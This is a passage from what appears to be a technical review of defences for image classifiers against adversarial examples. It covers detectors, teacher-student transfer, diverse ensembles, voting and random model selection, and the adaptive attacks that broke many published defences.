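where $A$ is the alarm score and $\alpha$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. Rojas tried 12 values of $\alpha$, with a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255) and a threshold that flagged one ordinary image in ten. The attack failed on MNIST, succeeded about 20% of the time on SVHN, and mostly succeeded on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Three other detectors also withstood it on MNIST, but on SVHN it beat them almost every time.

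The SVHN result is encouraging, but the attack took only 20 steps and never restarted from a different point. Rojas argues that a longer search would be impractical, since trying all 12 values took about 100 seconds per image. But an attacker who needs to fool the system with one image could easily wait longer.

Two results also give general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten detectors, many of which failed even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$.

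The classifier searches all the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one for any that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The original image is within this distance, so the search will find at least one. Any other accepted image is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so it must also have the correct label, or it would be an attack that the detector missed. The search would take far too long to run in practice, but if a detector works as claimed, such a classifier exists. For 12 of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr checked, this classifier would have been far more robust than any known one.

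If the true attack success rate on SVHN in the thesis were 20%, the classifier would withstand changes of about 13/255 on most house numbers. That would be surprisingly good for a method that trains its students only on ordinary images, so a stronger attack would probably succeed more often.

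## Does an attack that fools the teacher also fool the student?

Voting can't remove errors that the networks share, and renewing the student does little if the new one has the old one's weaknesses. Both defences depend on how often adversarial examples transfer from one network to another.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

A common explanation, which *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on, is that photographs contain two kinds of useful pattern. *Robust features*, such as the shape of an ear, survive small changes to the image. *Non-robust features* are faint patterns that correlate with the correct label but mean nothing to a person, and a small change can erase or replace them. A network trained only for accuracy will use both. The faint patterns belong to the data, so networks trained separately on the same photographs learn many of the same ones. If an attacker replaces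 a cat's faint patterns with a dog's, both networks classify the image as a dog.

Yang and colleagues have a way of isolating these patterns. Take a photograph $x$ of a cat and a photograph $x_s$ of a truck. Then look for a slightly altered truck that produces the same response as the cat at layer $l$ of network $i$:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_z \|f_i^l(z) - f_i^l(x)\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

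A person still sees a truck, but network $i$ should answer "cat". If another network also answers "cat", the two share a weakness.

Gradients give another way to see it. Suppose an attacker moves an input a distance $\varepsilon$ along the gradient of network $F$. The loss of network $G$ then rises by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell_G\|\cos\varphi + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients and $\beta$ limits how quickly $G$'s gradient can change from one input to the next. When the gradients point the same way, the attack works on $G$ about as well as an attack of its own would. When they are at right angles, the first term is zero and any damage has to come from the second.

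### How to count it

Papers differ in how they count transfer. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images that both networks classify correctly. 800 of the altered images fool $F$, and 400 of those also fool $G$. Both networks give the same wrong label to 300 of those 400.

- *TRS* (2021) defines transfer as the chance that both networks are right before the attack and wrong after it, which gives 40%.
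- Yang and colleagues start from the examples that fooled the first network, which gives 50%.
- Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, also require the same wrong label. Of the 800 examples, 37.5% qualify.

The last count matters most for a vote among three or more networks, because two fooled networks that choose different wrong labels don't form a majority.

### The best students respond to attacks as their teachers do

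If robust distillation worked perfectly, the student would match the teacher's answers on every altered image. Every adversarial example for one would then fool the other, and a second vote would add nothing. Wherever the two give different labels, at least one is wrong, so the disagreements a vote needs come from mistakes. Ideally, a student would copy the teacher's correct answers and ignore its errors. CIARD trains for something like this by pushing the student away from the clean teacher's mistakes, but that added only half a point of robust accuracy.

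*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* measures how alike teacher and student are under attack. Its experiments use 15 public robust networks as teachers for the same small student, a ResNet-18. Let $\delta_S$ be the change that most harms the student on a given image, and $\delta_T$ the one that most harms the teacher $f_T$. The image counts as transferable if

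$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x)\big) \ge \mathrm{KL}\big(f_T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,f_T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

In words, the student's adversarial example moves the teacher's output closer to the teacher's own worst case than to its original answer. These are four of the 15 teachers, with students trained by RSLAD:

| Teacher | Its size, in millions of weights | Teacher under AutoAttack | Transferable images | Student under AutoAttack |
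|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top network on RobustBench | 366 | 73.71% | 19.9% | 44.07% |
| Gowal2021 | 36 | 63.38% | 14.9% | 41.08% |
| Rebuffi2021 | 267 | 64.20% | 67.7% | 50.94% |
| Chen2021 | 46 | 56.94% | 98.1% | 52.21% |

Across all 15 teachers, a higher share of transferable images goes with a more robust student, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The correlation between the student's robustness and the teacher's own is about −0.3, so transfer is a better guide to choosing a teacher than the leaderboard.

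The paper also proposes a training method, SAAD, which gives more weight to images whose altered versions the teacher classifies with low confidence. With the top RobustBench network as teacher, SAAD raised the student's robust accuracy from 44.42% under RSLAD to 50.34%, and the share of transferable images from 19.9% to 32.6%. SAAD also averages the student's weights late in training, which can help by itself, so the reweighting may account for only part of the gains.

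It is reasonable to infer from this that a well-taught student makes a poor second voter, since the recipe that produces the best student also produces the one most like its teacher under attack. Confirming this would require counting the wrong labels that the two networks share, because the measure used here counts shifts in the teacher's output, not errors. AutoAttack fools the Chen2021 network on only about a third of the test images that it normally gets right, so the 98.1% figure can't mean that nearly all of the student's adversarial examples fool it. Often the teacher only becomes less confident in a correct answer. The experiments also don't include a vote, and they transfer attacks from student to teacher, while an attacker who has the fixed teacher would go the other way.

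### The attacker can train students too

Attackers can also use distillation. An attacker who can't see a system's weights can send it inputs, record the answers and train a substitute model to reproduce them. The whole deployed system, including its students, then serves as the teacher. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2017) describes attacks of this kind.

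Model Mimic Attack repeats this in rounds:

1. Send the target system a few images, including the one to be altered, and record its probabilities.
2. Train a small substitute until it reproduces all the recorded answers almost exactly.
3. Attack the substitute with projected gradient descent.
4. Send the results to the target. If it gives the same wrong label as the substitute, the attack has succeeded.
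5. Add the new images and the target's answers to the training set, and return to step 2.

Lukyanov and colleagues prove that this method finds a working adversarial example after a finite number of rounds. The substitute's adversarial examples all lie within the perturbation budget, so if the rounds continued indefinitely, a new example would eventually fall very close to an old one. The substitute already matches the target at the old example. If the difference between the two networks can't change abruptly, they must also nearly match at the new one, so the target misclassifies it as the substitute does.

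The guarantee holds only under these conditions:

- The target never changes, and it returns probabilities rather than just a label.
- Each new substitute matches all the recorded answers to within a small tolerance.
- The gradient of the difference between substitute and target stays below one fixed limit in every round.
- The attack on the substitute succeeds in every round.

The last condition assumes much of the conclusion. If no change within the budget could fool the target, substitutes that matched it at more and more points would eventually become just as hard to fool, and the attack on them would fail. The theorem therefore shows that an attacker will find an adversarial example if one exists, without bounding the number of rounds needed.

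Against an undefended ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average of 32.8 queries with a very small substitute and 530 with a ResNet-18, compared with 368 for Square Attack. These averages leave out failed attacks, and the target was weak, with only 82% accuracy on unaltered images. The perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, was also large.

Retraining seems to have contributed little. In the runs that succeeded, 66% of the examples fooled the target after one round and 67% after fifteen. Large input changes transfer easily to an undefended network, even from a substitute trained on ten answers.

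A changing student violates the theorem's first condition because some of the recorded answers come from an older version. But if renewals happen every 1,000 queries, as in the Morphence experiments, an attack that needs 33 queries could run about 30 times between renewals. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that returns only the winning label. For such a system, Lukyanov and colleagues think one could prove at most a probability of success.

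An attacker who knows the training recipe doesn't need queries at all. Song and colleagues' attack on DeepMTD, built on the attacker's own forks, already worked this way. The attacker can also check an example in advance. Suppose someone trains 40 students, builds an example on 20 of them and tries it on the other 20. If it fools all 20 of the held-out students, then with 95% confidence it will fool at least

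$$0.05^{1/20} \approx 86\%$$

of all the students that the recipe could produce. (The figure is lower if the attacker tried many examples and kept the luckiest.) This includes students that the operator hasn't trained yet, because each renewal is only another draw from the same recipe. Most images probably have no such example, but an attacker may need only one.

### Making students learn different features

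Mirzaeian, Kosecka and colleagues (2020), in *Diverse Knowledge Distillation (DKD)*, try to remove the shared weaknesses. They train students one at a time and penalise each new student for having internal features like those of the teacher and of all earlier students. Student $i$ minimises

$$(1-\zeta)\,\mathrm{CE} + \frac{\zeta}{i}\sum_{k}\cos\big(F_k(x), F_i(x)\big)$$

where CE is the usual loss on the correct labels, $F$ stands for the features at a chosen layer, and $k$ runs over the teacher and the earlier students. The weight $\zeta$ was 0.5 for CIFAR-10. There is little distillation left in this, since the loss uses the teacher only as something to avoid.

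Mirzaeian and colleagues compared three such students with three ordinary distilled students and three networks trained independently. The ordinary distilled students had slightly more similar features than the independent networks, so in this experiment imitation reduced the diversity that random starts provide.

They then made adversarial examples on a separate network, a VGG16, and took a majority vote. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

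| Attack on the separate network | Distilled students | Independent networks | DKD students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.01% | 93.85% | 95.61% |
| DeepFool | 79.72% | 82.65% | 89.81% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 80.14% | 90.22% | 92.45% |
| Fast gradient sign method, about 10/255 | 84.12% | 82.96% | 89.90% |
| Fast gradient sign method, about 20/255 | 74.76% | 72.67% | 73.93% |

DKD helps against small changes, but its advantage disappears when the changes are larger. In the last row, DKD's three students all gave different answers on 1,842 images, twice as often as the distilled students did. Mirzaeian and colleagues settle such cases by also considering each student's next-best labels, which raised DKD's accuracy to 77.63%.

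A student could satisfy the penalty and still keep every one of the teacher's weaknesses, because the units in a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them, and rearranging the next layer's weights to match, makes the features look different but leaves every answer unchanged. The table suggests that trained students usually don't keep all of the teacher's weaknesses, but low feature similarity alone is not evidence of safety.

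The tests with full access to the weights are also unconvincing. The attacker made a separate change for each student and added the changes together. At about 20/255, this attack left accuracy at 86.23%, while an attacker who had only the unrelated VGG16 lowered it to 77.63%. An attacker who knows more shouldn't do worse, so the changes probably cancelled one another out.

### Training each network on the others' weaknesses

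DVERGE works on the weaknesses directly. It trains each network to give the correct label to images that exploit the other networks' faint patterns:

$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i} L_{f_i}\big(x'_j,\, y_s\big)$$

In the earlier example, network $j$ classifies the altered truck as a cat, and network $i$ learns to classify it as a truck. The networks take turns, so they all keep becoming more different from one another. Each network only has to rely on different patterns from the others, whereas adversarial training requires a network to resist attacks on itself. These patterns include non-robust ones, which is why accuracy on ordinary images stays high.

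Yang and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between networks, using a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that every network classified correctly. Only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one DVERGE network also fooled another. The figure was 60% to 70% for ADP, an earlier method for making networks differ, and more than 80% between two of the three networks in GAL, another earlier method.

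By this measure, DVERGE nearly solves the problem, but Yang and colleagues concede that its accuracy against an attacker who has all the weights is "still quite low". When they added adversarial training, the networks did worse against large white-box attacks than networks given adversarial training alone. They suggest that a network has limited capacity, so learning diverse fragile patterns leaves less room for robust ones.

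Low transfer between pairs of networks doesn't stop an attack on all of them together. Such an attack searches for a change that fools every network, so it doesn't rely on a change made for one also fooling another.

### How much do different gradients help?

*TRS* puts a limit on what such an attacker can achieve. For a targeted attack on two networks $F$ and $G$, with a change of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, it proves that the chance of fooling both is at most

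$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

The symbols mean:

- $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on ordinary inputs.
- $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either network gives the attacker's target label before the attack.
- $B$ is the largest gradient length, and $\beta$ again limits how quickly the gradients change.
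- $\bar S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two networks' gradients on any input.

The bound applies only when the denominator is positive, which requires a small budget. The literal definition of $\ell_{\min}$ also includes images already in the target class. Their loss is close to zero, so the bound makes sense only if one excludes them.

The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, because the best direction for fooling both networks lies midway between them. The bracket equals 2 if the gradients are identical and 1.71 if they are always at right angles. Making the gradients completely different therefore shrinks this term by only 15%, the same reduction as making both gradients 15% shorter.

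The same geometry explains why diversity is a weak defence when the attacker has all the weights. Suppose three networks have equally long gradients, all at right angles to one another. An attacker who needs to fool two of them can move midway between their gradients, which has $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, of the full effect on each. A budget about 1.4 times as large makes up for the loss. Fooling 11 networks out of 20 this way would leave only 30% of the effect on each, so diversity should help much more in large ensembles, if that many networks can be trained to have such different gradients.

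*TRS* also gives a lower bound on transfer, roughly of the form $C - k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $S$ is now the lowest similarity between the gradients and $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. Some transfer is therefore unavoidable between smooth networks with similar gradients. This is a problem for distillation because IGDM, the method that did best in the adversarial distillation experiments, trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes along an attack. With all 15 teachers, IGDM produced the most robust student or one tied for most robust.

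The training method that goes with these bounds penalises both similar gradients and long ones:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla\ell_F, \nabla\ell_G)\big| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x - x\|_\infty\le\delta}\big(\|\nabla\ell_F(\hat x)\| + \|\nabla\ell_G(\hat x)\|\big)$$

The second part searches the neighbourhood of each image for the point where the gradients are longest, which makes the networks smoother around the image as well as at it. The results on CIFAR-10 show why this matters:

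| Training method | One-step attack, budget 0.02 | 50-step attack, budget 0.01 | 50-step attack, budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Different gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Different gradients, shorter at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Networks trained only to have different gradients resist single-step attacks because their gradients differ at the original image. After a few small steps, the gradients are no longer different enough, and accuracy falls to zero. Making the networks smoother keeps their gradients different farther from the original image, but it also makes each network harder to attack on its own, so not all of the gain comes from diversity.

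TRS has the best results under the longer attacks, but its 15.1% accuracy is poor for a budget of about 5/255. An ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps about 48% accuracy under AutoAttack at the larger budget of 8/255.

### Difference is more useful after a theft

An attacker who has stolen an old version of a model, but not its replacement, is in a much weaker position because they can't search for an input change that fools both. They have to rely on transfer, where a change that fools the old version also fools the new one, and DVERGE reduces this transfer. A method that adds little protection to a voting system could therefore add a good deal to a system that replaces its networks.

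The operator has to deliberately make the replacement different from the stolen version, as in Ding and colleagues' model versioning. A student that the operator only keeps training starts from the stolen weights, so at first its gradients are nearly the same as those of the thief's copy, and the lower bound on transfer fully applies.

Repeated thefts make this harder, because the fifth version has to differ from four stolen ones. DKD suits this situation because it trains each new student to differ from earlier ones that no longer change. DVERGE would need some adaptation. Yang and colleagues tested it with up to eight networks, but they trained all of them together to differ from each other, and an operator can't alter a version that someone has already stolen. Every earlier version also adds another set of altered images to each training step, so each replacement takes more computation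 to train than the last.

A patient attacker can still fool a replacement that is very different. If 3% to 6% of the old examples still work, as between DVERGE networks, an attacker who can submit them one after another will need about 17 to 33 tries on average to find one that works.

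## Do voting and random selection hold against attackers who know about them?

Even when attacks on one network rarely fool the others, an attacker who knows that the networks vote, or that the system picks one at random, can look for a change to the input that defeats the system as a whole. Researchers who have tried this on published defences have usually found them much weaker than first reported, though Devvrit and colleagues' vote over adversarially trained networks held up in their own adaptive tests.

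### Adding weak defences together

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each of three combinations and measured how much the attacker had to change an input to fool it.

*Feature squeezing* classifies an image three times: unchanged, with fewer colour levels, and after a smoothing filter. It flags the image as adversarial if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Reducing the colour levels should erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should erase large changes to a few. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the defence.

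Another way to combine networks is to have them vote. A generalist network sorts handwritten digits into all ten classes, and 20 specialists each cover only some of the classes. The specialists come in pairs that divide the ten classes between them, so exactly ten specialists cover any given digit. To get a unanimous wrong answer, the attacker has to fool 11 networks at once, the generalist and ten specialists.

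The last combination joins three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and rejects an image if any of them objects.

He and colleagues beat all three. These are the average Euclidean lengths of the changes they needed:

| Combination | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
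| Generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

The combinations make attacks harder, but on CIFAR-10 even the largest of these changes is well below 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 to every pixel value. Against the specialists, the attacker minimised the sum of the 11 networks' attack losses, which produced a unanimous wrong answer for every image.

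In the second row, beating the whole combination took a smaller change than beating one part of it, which looks impossible. The attack on the single part probably missed smaller changes that would have worked. Lengths like these are only upper limits on the smallest change an attacker needs.

The detectors also shared weaknesses. One of them looks for unusual values in the network's last hidden layer. Examples built to fool the other two also fooled this one 96% and 92% of the time, so it added almost nothing to the combination. Examples built to fool this detector fooled the others only about 20% of the time.

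### Three ensembles that failed

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences accepted at leading conferences. Most of the designers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Three of the thirteen were ensembles.

ADP, the diversity method that DVERGE later beat on transfer, averages its networks' probabilities. It trains them to agree on the correct class but spread the remaining probability differently across the other classes. For a photograph of a cat, one network might put "dog" second and another "truck", so that pushing the image towards "dog" wouldn't work equally well on both.

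Its designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Tramèr and colleagues took the same trained networks and strengthened the attack one step at a time:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test: 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
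| A different kind of attack on the survivors | 5% |
| The same attack, repeated a few times | 0% |

ADP resisted the original attack because the search was too short, not because anything in ADP blocks the gradient. Each of the ten steps was a tenth of the budget, so a pixel value could reach its limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. From a random starting point, it might have had to move up to twice as far. This may be why attacks from a random start did worse than attacks from the original image, which had made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious. The attack that finally broke ADP starts from a heavily altered image that the system already gets wrong, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

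EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions, one of them using only two bits. Tramèr and colleagues ignored the vote and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the average of the three networks' probabilities. An attacker needs only two of the votes, so targeting the average wastes effort on the third, but the attack still cut robust accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The designers had reported 13.5% at a budget three times as large, using 40 steps.

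The remaining ensemble uses *error-correcting codes*, a technique from telecommunications. Each network answers a different yes-or-no question, such as whether the image belongs to a particular group of five classes. The answers form a string of ones and zeros, and the system returns the class whose code is closest. If only a few networks are fooled, the closest code should still be the right one. The reported robust accuracy was 57% at 0.031, but the program took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing those steps and changing the attack's loss reduced the accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts each, reduced it to below 5%.

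The coding idea may have some value if implemented better. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, changed the architecture and found that the resulting ensembles resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ones. Adversarial training further improved their resistance.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) tested nine defences, including ADP and the error-correcting ensemble, against attackers who don't have the weights. The attacker instead trains a substitute model on the defended system's answers. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with having no defence.

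### A median taken across layers

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) take votes from within a single network by attaching a small classifier to each intermediate layer of a ResNet-152. When they attacked the final layer so that it classified the image as a different object, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted the original one. The network's input is a stack of four copies of the image at different resolutions, with random noise and small shifts added to each.

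Their combining rule, *CrossMax*, has three steps:

1. Subtract each voter's highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class gets zero.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any voter now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median across the voters. The class with the highest median wins.

(When the voters are layers of one network, the rule takes the third-highest score instead of the median, because the early layers are less accurate.)

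Suppose two of three voters narrowly prefer the correct class, and an attacker has fooled the third by a wide margin:

| | Correct class, before and after step 1 | Wrong class, before and after step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → −1 |
| Voter 2 | 1 → 0 | 0 → −1 |
| Voter 3, fooled | 0 → −5 | 5 → 0 |
| Median | 0 | −1 |

Step 2 changes nothing here because each class already has a zero. The correct class wins, as it would in a majority vote, but the rule still produces a score for every class.

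Without adversarial training, the reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. A little adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, both ahead of the best entries on RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images, which leaves a standard error of about four points, and they required three copies of the whole system. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also pointed out that attacks on their network produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which seemed to show that the gradients were informative and the attacks were working properly.

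Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original test of this defence was unreliable. They altered the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then always succeed, but the original attack found an example only 60% of the time.

One cause was the added noise, which changes the gradient every time the network runs. The other was CrossMax, which uses a median. The median depends on whichever voter is in the middle, and as soon as the attacker makes progress against that voter, a different one takes its place. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching to obstruct the attacker. It does obstruct gradient-based search, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

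Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version, and tried the results on the real defence. They used a single copy of the system, trained with the released code:

| Attack, at a budget of 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, built on the version with a plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
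| Also averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a better loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The final CIFAR-10 figure is less than a quarter of what an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 achieves. These tests used 100 images per dataset, but a drop of about 50 points is far larger than any plausible sampling error. The designers hadn't released the larger systems behind their best results, so nobody outside the team could run the same attack on them.

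The first version of the re-evaluation also contained an error, which led it to report robust accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025) explained the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the 8/255 limit in each round applied to the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. After four rounds the total change had reached about 30/255, and it could have grown to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake, and the table above gives the corrected figures. They now save the finished examples and check them with a separate program.

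Fort also reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. He adds that some successful attacks fool people too. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, labelled an altered picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain, as the network had. If this happens often, robust accuracy somewhat understates how well the defence works, but two pictures are too few to tell.

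### Choosing one network at random

A system can also pick one network at random for each query, as EI-MTD does. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) had already treated this as a game. The defender sets the probability of picking each network, and the attacker, who can learn these probabilities by watching the system, then chooses an attack.

Their MNIST experiment had three networks and a one-step attack made for each. Two of the networks are enough to show how the game works, one convolutional and one recurrent. The table gives the share of altered images that each network misclassifies:

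| Network that answers | Attack made for the convolutional network | Attack made for the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4% | 25.4% |
| Recurrent | 64.3% | 90.4% |

If the defender always uses the convolutional network, the attacker picks the matching attack and succeeds 88.4% of the time. Always using the recurrent network is slightly worse, at 90.4%. Now let the defender use the convolutional network with probability $p$. The two attacks succeed at rates of

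$$88.4p + 64.3(1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad 25.4p + 90.4(1-p)$$

The attacker will choose whichever attack succeeds more often, so the defender's best choice is the $p$ that makes the two success rates equal. This is about 0.29, and both attacks then succeed 71.3% of the time. Choosing randomly between the two networks cuts the error rate by 17 points, even though each network alone has almost no resistance to attack.

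Adding the third network to the game improves this only to about 71%. How often each network is used matters more, since using all three equally often gives an error rate of 76%. Sengupta and colleagues report 42% accuracy under attack with six networks on ImageNet, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone.

Random choice helped less when the three MNIST networks were adversarially trained. The listed payoffs imply an error rate of about 16% for the best mixture and 20% for the best single network. The paper's text gives 24% for the mixture, which is roughly what choosing each network with equal probability would produce. The figures for the strongest attack in that game come from only 20 images.

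The game has the same gap as EI-MTD's, because every attack on the attacker's list was made for a single network. Suppose the attacker adds one made for both networks that fools each of them 85% of the time. The defender's error rate is then at least 85%, whatever probabilities it uses to choose between the networks, and almost all of the 17-point gain disappears.

### Attacking the expected loss

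The usual way to build such an attack is to follow the gradient of the *expected loss*, the average over all the networks the system might use:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\nabla_x L_i(x+\delta,\,y)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the probability of using network $i$. If the randomness comes from noise instead of a short list of networks, the attacker runs the system many times at each step and averages the gradients.

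Attackers have to do the averaging while they search for an adversarial example. *Mixup inference*, another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, blends each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its designers tested it by making several adversarial examples separately and averaging the resulting changes to the input, which left robust accuracy at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues took the gradient through the whole blending process at every step, which lowered robust accuracy to 43.9%, close to the underlying network's 42.5% without the defence.

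Tests with this kind of attack seemed to confirm that random choice works. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) built a random mixture of adversarially trained classifiers and attacked its expected loss on CIFAR-10. The mixture kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for standard adversarial training.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the attack itself was at fault. Suppose a system uses two networks equally often, and fooling either one takes a change of length 1, but in directions 120 degrees apart. The attacker's budget is 1.2. The gradient of the expected loss points midway between the two directions, at 60 degrees to each, so using the whole budget that way makes progress of only

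$$1.2 \times \cos 60^\circ = 0.6$$

against each network. Both still give the right answer, and the test records a perfect defence. If the attacker had gone straight for one network and ignored the other, the system would have been wrong half the time. When the two directions are exactly opposite, the gradients can cancel and the search never moves at all.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, deals with the networks one after another. In its simplest form, for linear classifiers, it works like this:

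1. Start with no change, and list the classifiers from the most to the least frequently used.
2. For the next classifier on the list, find the direction that fools it with the smallest change.
3. Add enough of that change to the running total to fool this classifier, if the budget allows, and scale the result to fit the budget.
4. Keep the new total unless it raises the system's expected accuracy. Then return to step 2.

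If all the classifiers label the original input correctly and some change within the budget can fool at least one of them, this procedure is guaranteed to find such a change. Attacking the expected loss doesn't guarantee this.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC to test two-network mixtures built by Pinot and colleagues' method, in five architectures. Under the older attack, the mixtures' robust accuracy had been roughly 15 points higher than that of a single adversarially trained network. Under ARC, it was lower than the single network's in all five architectures.

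A mixture can't be easier to fool than the average of its members, weighted by how often the system uses each one. At least one member of each pair must therefore have been less robust than the single network the pair was compared with. Similarly, in Ares, adding an undefended network to a robust one made the pool fail sooner.

ARC also casts doubt on training networks to have different gradients, as GAL and TRS do. The more the gradients differ, the more they cancel when averaged, which weakens attacks on the expected loss. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from a weaker test rather than greater robustness.

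### When a random mixture really is better

There is a sound theoretical case for random choice, but it supports a smaller benefit than the early experiments seemed to show. Pinot and colleagues study a game that penalises the attacker either for each input altered or for the size of the change. The attacker then does best by altering only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. A defender who knew this could reverse the label in the strip where the altered inputs land. The attacker would respond by changing the attack, and the defender would adapt again, so no pair of fixed strategies is stable. Pinot and colleagues prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case.

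The theorem depends on penalising the attacker for changing inputs. Without that penalty, the attacker can move every input as far as the budget allows, and there may be a stable outcome in which the defender can do nothing useful. The theorem also shows only that a better mixture exists, so it doesn't help in judging a particular pool of trained networks.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the theory to attackers who also randomise. It proves that the *duality gap* is then zero, meaning that neither side gains by moving second. In the MNIST game, if both sides must make a fixed choice, the attacker succeeds 88.4% of the time when the defender chooses first and 64.3% when the attacker does. If both can randomise, the attacker succeeds 71.3% of the time in either order.

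For two networks that already exist, simple counting shows where any gain must come from. Sort the test images into these groups:

- On a share $a$, an attacker can fool only the first network.
- On a share $b$, only the second.
- On a share $c$, either one, but no single change fools both.
- On a share $d$, one change fools both.

The first network alone is wrong on $a+c+d$ of the images, and the second on $b+c+d$. A system that picks between them with equal probability has an error rate of

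$$\frac{a+b+c}{2} + d$$

This beats both networks only if $c$ is larger than the difference between $a$ and $b$. All of the benefit comes from images on which the attacker has to choose which network to fool, so if $c$ is zero, no choice of probabilities can beat the better network.

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are 10% each, and $c$ and $d$ are 20% each. Either network alone is wrong 50% of the time, and the mixture is wrong 40% of the time. If an attack on the expected loss always chose a midway perturbation on the third group, it would fool neither network there, and the error rate would be only 30%.

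The benefit of adding networks is also limited. A system that picks randomly among $M$ networks must use at least one of them with probability $1/M$ or more, and an attacker can target that one. The mixture's error rate under attack is therefore at least $1/M$ of the best single network's. Two networks can at best halve the error rate, and only if no single change to an input fools both.

Picking one network at random takes less computation than voting, but it is weaker against an attacker who can try again. Suppose an attacker can alter an image to fool any one of three networks, but never two at once. A majority vote would classify the altered image correctly every time, while a system that picks one network at random for each query would get it wrong a third of the time. An attacker who submitted the same image six times to the random system would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least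 once.

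## Do defences that keep changing hold against attackers who adapt?

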